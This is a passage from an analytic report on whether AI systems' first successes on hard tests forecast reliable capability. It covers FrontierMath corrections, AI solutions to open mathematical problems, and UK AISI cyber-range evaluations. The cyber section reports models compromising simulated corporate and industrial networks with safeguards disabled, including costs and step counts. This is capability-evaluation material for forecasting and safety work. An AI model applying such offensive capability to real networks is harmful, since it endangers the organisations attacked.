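The scores are also noisy. For Gemini 3 Pro's 19%, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives a standard error of six percentage points, or about three problems, which is as large as the errors being compared. Gemini also lost three of its 48 answers to connection failures, and Epoch AI marked them wrong. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

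The number of problems ever solved doesn't predict when the next record will come. Models had solved 19% of Tier 4 at least once by October 2025, and a single run had matched that by January 2026, so the lead was three months at most. That much warning is useful for planning the next test, but it leaves little time to prepare for anything else.

### The June 2026 correction

All these counts assume that a model gets credit for each problem it solves. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its own models, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, which mathematicians checked one by one.

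Epoch AI released the new version on 12 June. Its changelog lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. Together, these make up 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical" and reported that scores rose across the board while the models' ranking stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

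A wrong answer key keeps the measured success rate on a problem at zero, no matter how able the model is or how often it tries. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes wrong keys from two other faults, ambiguous questions and graders that reject a correct answer over its format, for instance by accepting "4" but not "4.00".

In January 2026, Epoch AI checked GPT-5.2 Pro's run and found errors in two problems. For one Tier 4 problem, a faulty grader had rejected correct answers from five models, the earliest of them GPT-5 Pro, so the problem was first solved earlier than the record showed. The other problem was misstated. When Epoch AI gave a corrected statement to every model that had scored above 10%, only two settings of GPT-5.2 solved it.

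A similar audit in physics shows that extra attempts don't make up for such faults. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures on three sets of problems drawn from public sources and blamed the benchmark or its grader for 148 of them. After they excluded flawed questions and fixed the grading, the average score rose by 46 points and the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose by 43. If the low scores had come from unreliable models, four attempts would have recovered much of the lost credit even before the correction.

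Faulty problems also make up a larger share of the unsolved problems as models improve. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's problems have incorrect answer keys. When a model solves 30% of the sound problems, the faulty ones make up 14% of its failures. When it solves 90% of the sound problems, they make up more than half. An analyst who studies the last few unsolved problems to learn what AI cannot do may therefore be studying errors in the benchmark.

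### What the correction does to the estimated ceiling

Burnham allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but Epoch AI eventually corrected or removed 43% of Tiers 1–3. His 70% ceiling left 30% of the problems out of reach, and errors could account for all of them, so every sound problem may have been solvable.

How far to revise the estimate depends on how many of the faulty problems were also unsolved. If faults were as common among the 290 private problems as in Tiers 1–3 overall, about 124 of them were faulty. Models had never solved 125. If all the faulty problems were among those 125, models had already solved 165 of the 166 sound ones by October 2025. If the faults were unrelated to which problems were solved, the true share solved was still 57%. The changelog gives the number of corrections but not how many were to problems that models had failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell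 where in this range the true share falls.

There is some indirect evidence of a large overlap. On the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted to other benchmarks, the logarithm of pass@k moves towards zero by the same proportion with each doubling of attempts. In Burnham's GPT-5 data, it moved 14% closer to zero at the first doubling but only 4% closer at the last. Problems with a success rate of exactly zero would cause this slowdown. Wrong answer keys create such problems, but problems beyond the model's ability would have the same effect.

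The rise in scores points the same way, but how much of it reflects greater capability is unknown. If every fault in Tiers 1–3 had blocked credit, GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version would have meant solving about 87% of the sound problems, as high as Claude Fable 5's score on the new version. That is an upper limit, and Fable 5 is surely better at mathematics than GPT-5.4 Pro. But nobody can treat the difference between 50% and 87% as a capability jump without running both models on the same version.

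Tier 4 has the same problem. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the corrected tier, or roughly 31 of its 41 private problems. Before GPT-5.5, all models together had solved only 20 of the 48 problems in the old version. The increase of 11 problems is, at face value, far larger than the ever-solved count suggested, but Epoch AI had also corrected 12 problems. By then, the gap between the ever-solved count and the single-run record had shrunk to two problems, the lowest in the series, which would have led a forecaster to expect slow progress. The published data don't settle whether the gap failed to predict a large jump or errors in the old answer keys had made the models' earlier scores much too low.

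### First solves by shortcut

Burnham's argument assumes that a model which solves a problem has found the right ideas for it. FrontierMath can't confirm this, because it grades only the final answer, as Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes. Several of the Tier 4 first solves used approaches the problem writers hadn't intended.

The one new problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved is the clearest case. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allow web searches, and finding a forgotten paper is a useful research skill, but it isn't the skill the author meant to test.

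Earlier, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had each been the first model to solve a different problem by Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics (the use of calculus to count discrete structures). Pantone accepted the solutions but noted that they relied on numerical shortcuts. Models solved the first three problems around the launch of Tier 4 in July 2025, but according to 量子位 they used correct assumptions without properly justifying them. In total, at least six of the first 20 solves came with reservations.

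A solution found through a shortcut can still predict later success on the same problem. GPT-5.2 Pro solved both of Pantone's problems again, and any later model that can search the web may find the 2011 preprint. Such a solution is much weaker evidence about similar problems, which may have no convenient paper or numerical pattern. One author whose problem was still unsolved in January thought that models failed on it for a related reason: they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it, and trying might have shown that the truth was subtler.

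After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. Posing a harder version is an easy way to test whether a first solve generalises, and it would be more informative than rerunning the original problem. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a solution to his own problem favourably overall, but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour.

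### Every problem solved at least once

When Tier 4 was new, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 83.0% on the corrected tier and Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported a score of 98%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

On 12 September, 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated. That problem was also by Pantone, and this time he found the model's solution quite close to his own. Open research problems are still much harder for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 3% on 68 of them in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

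These results let us check whether the early first solves were false alarms. Models had solved nine Tier 4 problems by October 2025. Eleven months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems in the corrected tier, so it failed on at most one of the original nine still in the tier. A single run can't establish that the model solves each problem at least half the time, but it would be unlikely to score this high if it were unreliable on many of them.

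GPT-6 Astra also solved nearly all of the problems that had no earlier solve. When GPT-5.4's results were announced, 28 problems had never been solved. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI later removed were among them, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 20 of the remaining 21 in that one run, some in corrected form. Whether a problem had a first solve in early 2026 therefore made little difference to whether it was solved by September.

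## Open mathematical problems: first solutions without a known number of attempts

Epoch AI can run every new model on the ordinary FrontierMath problems and count its failures, because the people who wrote the problems know the answers. Nobody kept such a count when AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems. The public record consists mostly of announced successes, and within a year the problems in it went from little-known puzzles to the Riemann hypothesis.

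### The sequence in 2026

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026, it noted that AI had already solved several Erdős problems but said it was hard to tell how significant these results were. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's latest model shows breakthroughs in solving longstanding math problems* reported that AI systems had made progress on their own in some cases and had helped by finding earlier research in others. In March, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve the conjecture that Will Brian had rated "moderately interesting", the first problem solved on Epoch AI's new benchmark. By early May, a 23-year-old had used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years. It took just over 80 minutes, according to the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026).

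The next results concerned famous problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have a polynomial inverse. He said he found it using Claude Fable 5.

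On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that an internal version of Astra, the company's next major model, had found on ten problems. None of the problems had seen progress on its main question for at least a decade. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that the equations for the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down in finite time, which answered a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Mathematicians had solved only one of the others since the institute published the list in 2000, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says AI solved one of math’s hardest problems in days* (2026).

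OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems on 6 October. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had made with Claude. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function in a certain vertical strip lie on the strip's centre line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

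| Date in 2026 | Problem | AI system | Time since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January | Several Erdős problems, mostly obscure | Google and OpenAI models | – |
| March | Brian and Larson's conjecture | GPT-5.4 Pro | about 2 months |
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture | Unreleased OpenAI model | about 2 months |
| 19 July | Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | 60 days |
| 1 August | Ten problems in several fields | Internal version of Astra | 13 days |
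| 8 September | Navier–Stokes | Internal OpenAI model | 38 days |
| 6 October | 372 problems | Internal OpenAI model | 28 days |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Claude | 45 days |

The gaps do not shrink steadily, and they measure the time between announcements, which can come long after AI found the results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and had discussed a constraint on the timing of his announcement with the leadership of Anthropic, his employer. OpenAI released its results in batches. The table is therefore a poor basis for estimating how quickly one first solution leads to the next.

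### Whether the minor solves were a warning

The order of events fits the idea that solutions to minor problems precede solutions to major ones. AI went from a problem in the lowest of Epoch AI's four grades of significance to the unit distance conjecture in about two months, and to a Millennium Prize problem 111 days after that. A forecaster who took January's Erdős solutions as a sign that AI would solve much harder open problems within a year would have been right.

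Many experts had good reasons to discount those early solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, had criticised using the problems as a benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that AI had solved many of the obscure ones by modifying well-known techniques in straightforward ways. They make an exception for three problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and call AI's solutions to these a "watershed moment". Bloom's criticism of the early solutions was accurate, but it didn't predict well how soon AI would solve harder problems.

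The early solves gave little indication of how large the later advances would be. Nothing about Brian's conjecture suggested that a Millennium Prize problem was six months away rather than six years. The section on forecasting tournaments covers what forecasters expected. It is also impossible to calculate a false-alarm rate from one sequence of events. Nearly every measure of AI's mathematical ability rose in 2026, so almost any change in January would look like a leading indicator in hindsight. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, according to The Decoder, although part of that rise may come from the corrected answer keys.

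OpenAI's October release also contained a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, 45 days before the full proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes it as the first proof that a whole band of the critical strip contains no zeros. It rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that no one had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. An expert who took the result as a sign that the full proof was near would have been right, but it probably wasn't a step towards Alpöge's proof, because he was at another company and had been working on the full hypothesis for months. At most it was evidence that the problem had come within reach of AI.

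It is too early to say whether solutions to famous problems predict a broad jump outside mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, asks whether the Riemann proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". One reason for doubt is that mathematics, like chess and Go, may be unusually easy for AI because it is so formal. Epoch AI raised this possibility in January, before any of its open problems had been solved.

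### Tao's objections, and a fifth from Epoch AI

The mathematician Terence Tao has been the most prominent critic of drawing conclusions from this record. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), he described AI models as very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In a lecture that summer at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, he argued that most evidence of this kind had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom list four shortcomings he identified in the lecture and add one of their own.

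Unreported failures are the most serious problem for a forecaster. OpenAI called its ten August results a "selection" and did not state how many other problems the model had attempted. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out this omission on the day of the release. If the model had tried twenty problems, its success rate would be an extraordinary 50%. If it had tried 2,000, the rate would be 0.5%, and it might well solve none of the next hundred problems it tried.

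Tao also objected that companies often leave out the cost. OpenAI did give a figure in August, writing that the tokens needed to find solutions to "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000. That suggests about $200 for each of the ten, but Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 each. Neither reading includes failed attempts. For Navier–Stokes, the company used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), and spent millions of dollars on computing. A first solution at that price is weak evidence of what users with ordinary budgets will be able to do, at least until costs fall.

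Human help is harder to measure than cost. The people who got these results often understood the mathematics well and may have steered the AI towards the solution, but they rarely published their prompts. According to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine account, the Riemann proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Such a proof is good evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together, but weaker evidence of what the system can do alone.

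Researchers can test whether a solution depended on human help by repeating the work without it. After Barreto and Price got their solution to Brian's problem, Epoch AI gave the problem to other models in its own scaffold, the software that lets a model work on a task over many steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and a version of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort all solved it at least some of the time, so the solution did not depend on two skilled users or on one unusual model. Epoch AI did not give success rates, so it is unclear whether any of these models could solve the problem reliably.

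Tao's remaining objection is that part or all of a solution may already be in the literature. The best-known case came in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's website listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

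A forecaster who believed Weil's announcement and expected AI to solve open problems soon would have been right by January, even though the announced solutions were not new and came from forgotten papers. Finding such papers is useful and may have helped with some of the later solutions, but it is a different skill from finding a new proof, and progress in one doesn't necessarily lead to progress in the other.

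It is often hard to separate original work from reuse of known work. A model can copy a solution, slightly adapt a known argument, or combine several known results in a new way, and mathematicians routinely combine results like this too. Using open problems rules out copying a complete solution, but not adapting or combining known results. As of July, Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive contributions had consisted of applying known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

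The fifth shortcoming, which Adamczewski and Bloom added, is that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. The date of a first solve may therefore reflect when someone first tried the problem, rather than when AI first became able to solve it. For example, models from three companies could solve Brian's problem by the time Epoch AI announced the first solution, and nobody knows whether older models could have too. A first solve can thus give forecasters too little lead time, because the ability may have existed for months before anyone noticed.

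In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on the lecture, Tao sets aside the dispute over capabilities. He assumes that AI will become capable of mathematical research and asks what the goals of that research should be.

### Early attempts to count the failures

FrontierMath: Open Problems was Epoch AI's first attempt to set a list of unsolved problems in advance. It began with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the time Adamczewski and Bloom described it. The mathematicians who contributed the first 14 estimated how long the best-placed expert would need to have a 50% chance of solving each one. Their estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

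Before any problem was solved, Epoch AI also published a list of reasons to discount a future solution. These included help from humans, an overlooked earlier result, a brute-force search on a supercomputer and an error in the program that checks answers. Publishing the list in advance makes it harder for sceptics to invent new reasons after a success or for enthusiasts to ignore those already listed.

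The benchmark can show how significant a problem AI can solve, but its scores cannot be compared across models, because Epoch AI withdraws solved problems and later models face a different and probably harder list. Epoch AI also estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, which makes failures on any single problem hard to interpret.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but never published, so every problem is known to be solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of the first round and shared its attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had thirty expert referees grade 39 submissions. At least one submission passed for seven of the ten problems. These successes would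 be firsts only for AI, but the number of failures is public.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements that people had translated into Lean by then. The system settled nine (2.5%). Several of the nine were parts or variants of a problem, and the system unambiguously resolved only four problems.

### FrontierMath Erdős: 68 problems at $300 each

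Epoch AI designed FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, to meet all five objections, although using open problems only partly answers the one about earlier literature. Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. The model has no human guidance or internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

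GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. Fable 5 had helped Alpöge refute the Jacobian conjecture six weeks earlier. Its score of zero doesn't diminish that result, but it shows that one famous success is weak evidence of how a model will do on the next hard problem.

The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the disproof cost $405, slightly over budget. Counting it would have raised the model's score from 3% to 4%. The conjecture was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is to determine how large the numbers in a set must be if no two different selections from the set have the same sum.

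Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with more money and a different setup. The extra attempts don't count towards the benchmark score, but they provide a rare record of repeated attempts at open problems.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
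| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on the five problems it solved at least once. This overstates its reliability, because a problem needed at least one success to be among the five. Excluding one success per problem, it succeeded in 9 of the other 15 attempts. Its average success rate on the 56 other problems was probably below 2%. METR found the same split between near-certain success and near-certain failure on its much easier tasks.

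For problems 74 and 126, the first solve gave forecasters no measurable early warning of reliability, because the first model that could solve them did so on every attempt. The solutions don't seem to come from one lucky idea, either. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six solutions to problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also used three.

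The extra attempts raised the number of problems solved from two to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI reports Bloom's rough estimate that all AI systems together had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026. A single model matched or exceeded that total in this evaluation.

A low score on this benchmark may understate a model's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet include. If the unit distance conjecture had been on the benchmark's list, a model might have found the right argument and still scored zero on it.

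### The October release: 372 results from about 4,000 problems

OpenAI disclosed the number of problems attempted for its October release. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and it grouped the resulting papers into 372 results. The success rate was about 9.3%, roughly three times GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath Erdős. By November, Quanta Magazine had counted 377 results.

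The two rates define success differently. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 results fully solve the problem and another 27% solve special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to 5.9%. FrontierMath Erdős also requires a Lean proof, and 42% of the October results had a complete one, which is 3.9% of the problems posed, so applying that standard removes most of the difference between the two rates.

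| What counts as a success | Rate |
|---|---|
| October release, any result | 9.3% |
| October release, full solutions | 5.9% |
| October release, results with a complete Lean proof | 3.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 2.9% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | 7.4% |

Chance could explain the rest. With two successes in 68 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 10%, which includes all the October figures.

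The tests also differed in model, procedure and choice of problems. The October results came from the unreleased model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, not from the version of GPT-6 Astra that Epoch AI tested. OpenAI could write up its proofs first and translate them into Lean later, whereas Epoch AI's budget had to cover both steps. Bloom picked some of the hardest Erdős problems, while OpenAI's list covered most areas of mathematics. At least 90 of the problems OpenAI reported solving are on a list of the 500 open problems rated most important by AI systems. Its success rate on these prominent problems was therefore at least 18%, twice its overall rate. This suggests that OpenAI's problems were not simply easier, although an important problem is not always especially hard.

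OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, and each success took attempts at about eleven problems, the full cost of a result was between $1,100 and $11,000. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution for GPT-6 Astra.

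Human help probably mattered less in the October results than in the Riemann proof. A single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). An exception was the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI said did not come from the standard procedure. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change the overall rate much.

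Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Rates of 3%, 9% and 45% within a few weeks of each other can't all measure the same thing, and the most likely reason for the spread is the choice of problems. That choice also affects the comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 3% and the 2.5% that Tsoukalas and colleagues achieved on a broad set of Erdős statements. GPT-6 Astra faced much harder problems, so the improvement was large even though the two rates are nearly equal.

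Outsiders can't settle these questions by running the October model, because OpenAI has not released it. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. If OpenAI had agreed, the number of announced first solves would have fallen even if the models had kept improving.

### What an average could have shown

The average score on a list of open problems stays at zero until the first solve, so it cannot be used to predict that solve. On FrontierMath: Open Problems, the score cannot rise afterwards either, because solved problems leave the list.

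The fairer comparison is with average scores on problems that people had already solved, and these did provide a warning. In January, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve "warm-up" problems, versions of its open problems with known solutions. On the open problems themselves, the models showed little promise and sometimes gave up. Yet Epoch AI wrote that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved, citing mainly the rapid progress from school mathematics to problems designed for top experts. The first solution on its benchmark came two months later. As evidence that AI would soon solve open problems, the averages were therefore available at least as early as the March solution, though Epoch AI also had the Erdős solutions as evidence.

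By September these averages were much less informative. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored above 80% on Tier 4 but solved none of Bloom's 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% and solved two. Tier 4 had become too easy to separate the strongest models, and FrontierMath Erdős was too hard for most of them.

GPT-6 Astra's average score of 3% was also weak evidence of an advance. If all five models had been equally likely to produce each of the two solutions, the chance that both came from GPT-6 Astra would have been 4%, or 25% in a comparison with just one other model. The repeated attempts were much stronger evidence. GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, while the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. If those models had had a 50% chance of solving either problem on each attempt, the probability of eight failures would have been only 0.4%. The advance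 was therefore clearer from which problems GPT-6 Astra solved, and how often it could solve them again, than from its average score.

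## Cyber security tests: from first completion to reliable completion

Epoch AI repeated its attempts at open problems mainly for one model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, routinely repeats its tests of how well AI systems can attack computer networks. It gives the same tests to successive models and publishes the number of attempts along with the successes, so its results come closer than the mathematical record to measuring lead time directly.

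AISI uses two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must find a weakness in a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 of these tasks that AISI uses, at four levels of difficulty. Only eight are at expert level, which usually requires more than ten years' experience. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

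### Four lead times

| Test | First completion | Success in at least half of attempts | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges | 2025, none before April | About March 2026 | About 11 months |
| The Last Ones | April 2026 (3 of 10 runs) | May 2026 (6 of 10) | About 1 month |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 (3 of 10 runs) | Not by May 2026 | Unknown |
| Zero Energy | Reported December 2026 (every completed run) | The same models | None |

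AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. GPT-5.4, which was in use by March, had probably already passed 50%. *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news, gives AISI's figure for GPT-5.4 as 52.4%, but it also gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Both Mythos Preview figures would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each, in which case they differ by only five successes out of 105.

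Some of the rise over that year may come from larger token budgets. AISI's chart of expert-level results starts with models from August 2025 and covers attempts of up to 50 million tokens, while its chart for easier tasks covers attempts of up to 2.5 million. If the first expert-level completions came under a smaller limit, the rise in percentages overstates how much the models improved.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a later version of the model finished in six of ten. Ten runs are too few to measure the improvement well. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the later one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. GPT-5.5 finished three of its ten runs, so by May only one model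 had finished more than half of its runs.

The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts; the April version had not completed it. Nobody had released a new model between the two versions that could have alerted an outside observer.

The expert-level figure is an average over many tasks, while each range is a single task. An average tends to rise more slowly than success on a single task, as METR's data also suggested, so these lead times don't show that the warning period is shrinking from a year to nothing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives another average, the share of AISI's hour-long software tasks that models completed, which rose even more slowly, from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025.

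In three of the four cases, models succeeded in half of their attempts either at the time of the first completion or within a year of it. No case is a clear false alarm, although Cooling Tower could still become one. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, especially as models were improving quickly on nearly every cyber test that AISI ran.

### Steps completed before anyone finished

The average number of steps that models completed on The Last Ones rose long before any model completed all 32. With 10 million tokens per run, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting only full completions would have shown no progress until April.

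A forecaster could have turned the 16 steps into a rough estimate of the completion rate. Suppose each step has the same chance of success, q, and a run ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

q + q² + ... + q³²

which equals 16 when q is about 95.3%. A model with that q would finish the whole range in about 21% of its runs, or two out of ten. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten, which would happen about 9% of the time under this assumption. The estimate was therefore probably too high, most likely because some later steps are harder, but it correctly implied that a first completion was close.

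Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps came from the same runs as the first completions, so it gave no advance warning of them. Across ten runs, the three complete ones accounted for 96 of the 220 steps and about four fifths of the increase over Opus 4.6's average of 16. The other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. The early warning was Opus 4.6's result in February, about two months before the first completions.

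Step counts can also mislead about how soon a model will complete a range. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the industrial equipment. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range three times, sooner than the April stopping point suggested.

AISI found a similar difficulty with GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11, then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a skill needed for the next step or could no longer plan over such a long attack. The difference matters for forecasting, because a model that lacks one skill may complete most of the remaining steps as soon as it learns that skill, whereas a model that can't sustain a plan will probably improve more gradually.

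The number of steps a model completes also depends on spending. In AISI's tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, and AISI expected further gains beyond 100 million. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. The first completion in April was therefore the first at a particular budget, and a patient attacker with more money might have completed the test with an older model.

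### Zero Energy: reliable from the first success

After April, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes as a company network with a reviewed security design and no intentionally planted route to compromise, so a model has to find an unintended one.

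AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. At 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is above 78% and GPT-6 Astra's is above 76%.

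AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence about attacks on a well-defended company than it seems. But if the error also applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, it can't explain why that model failed every time.

There was no lead time here between a first completion and reliable success, so a forecaster who waited for one success as a warning of later reliability would have had no time to use it. An unreleased checkpoint between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra might have succeeded occasionally, as the April version of Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. More frequent testing inside the company could have revealed such a stage, but people outside could judge only from the released models.

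It is unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol's partial progress on Zero Energy gave warning of a full solution. A network without a planted route has no fixed sequence like the 32 steps of The Last Ones, so evaluators need other milestones, such as control of particular machines. If GPT-5.6 Sol often reached such milestones and failed only at the end, partial credit would have given a warning that counting completions did not. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) likewise describes the institute as caught off guard. Any partial progress had therefore not led AISI to expect success this soon.

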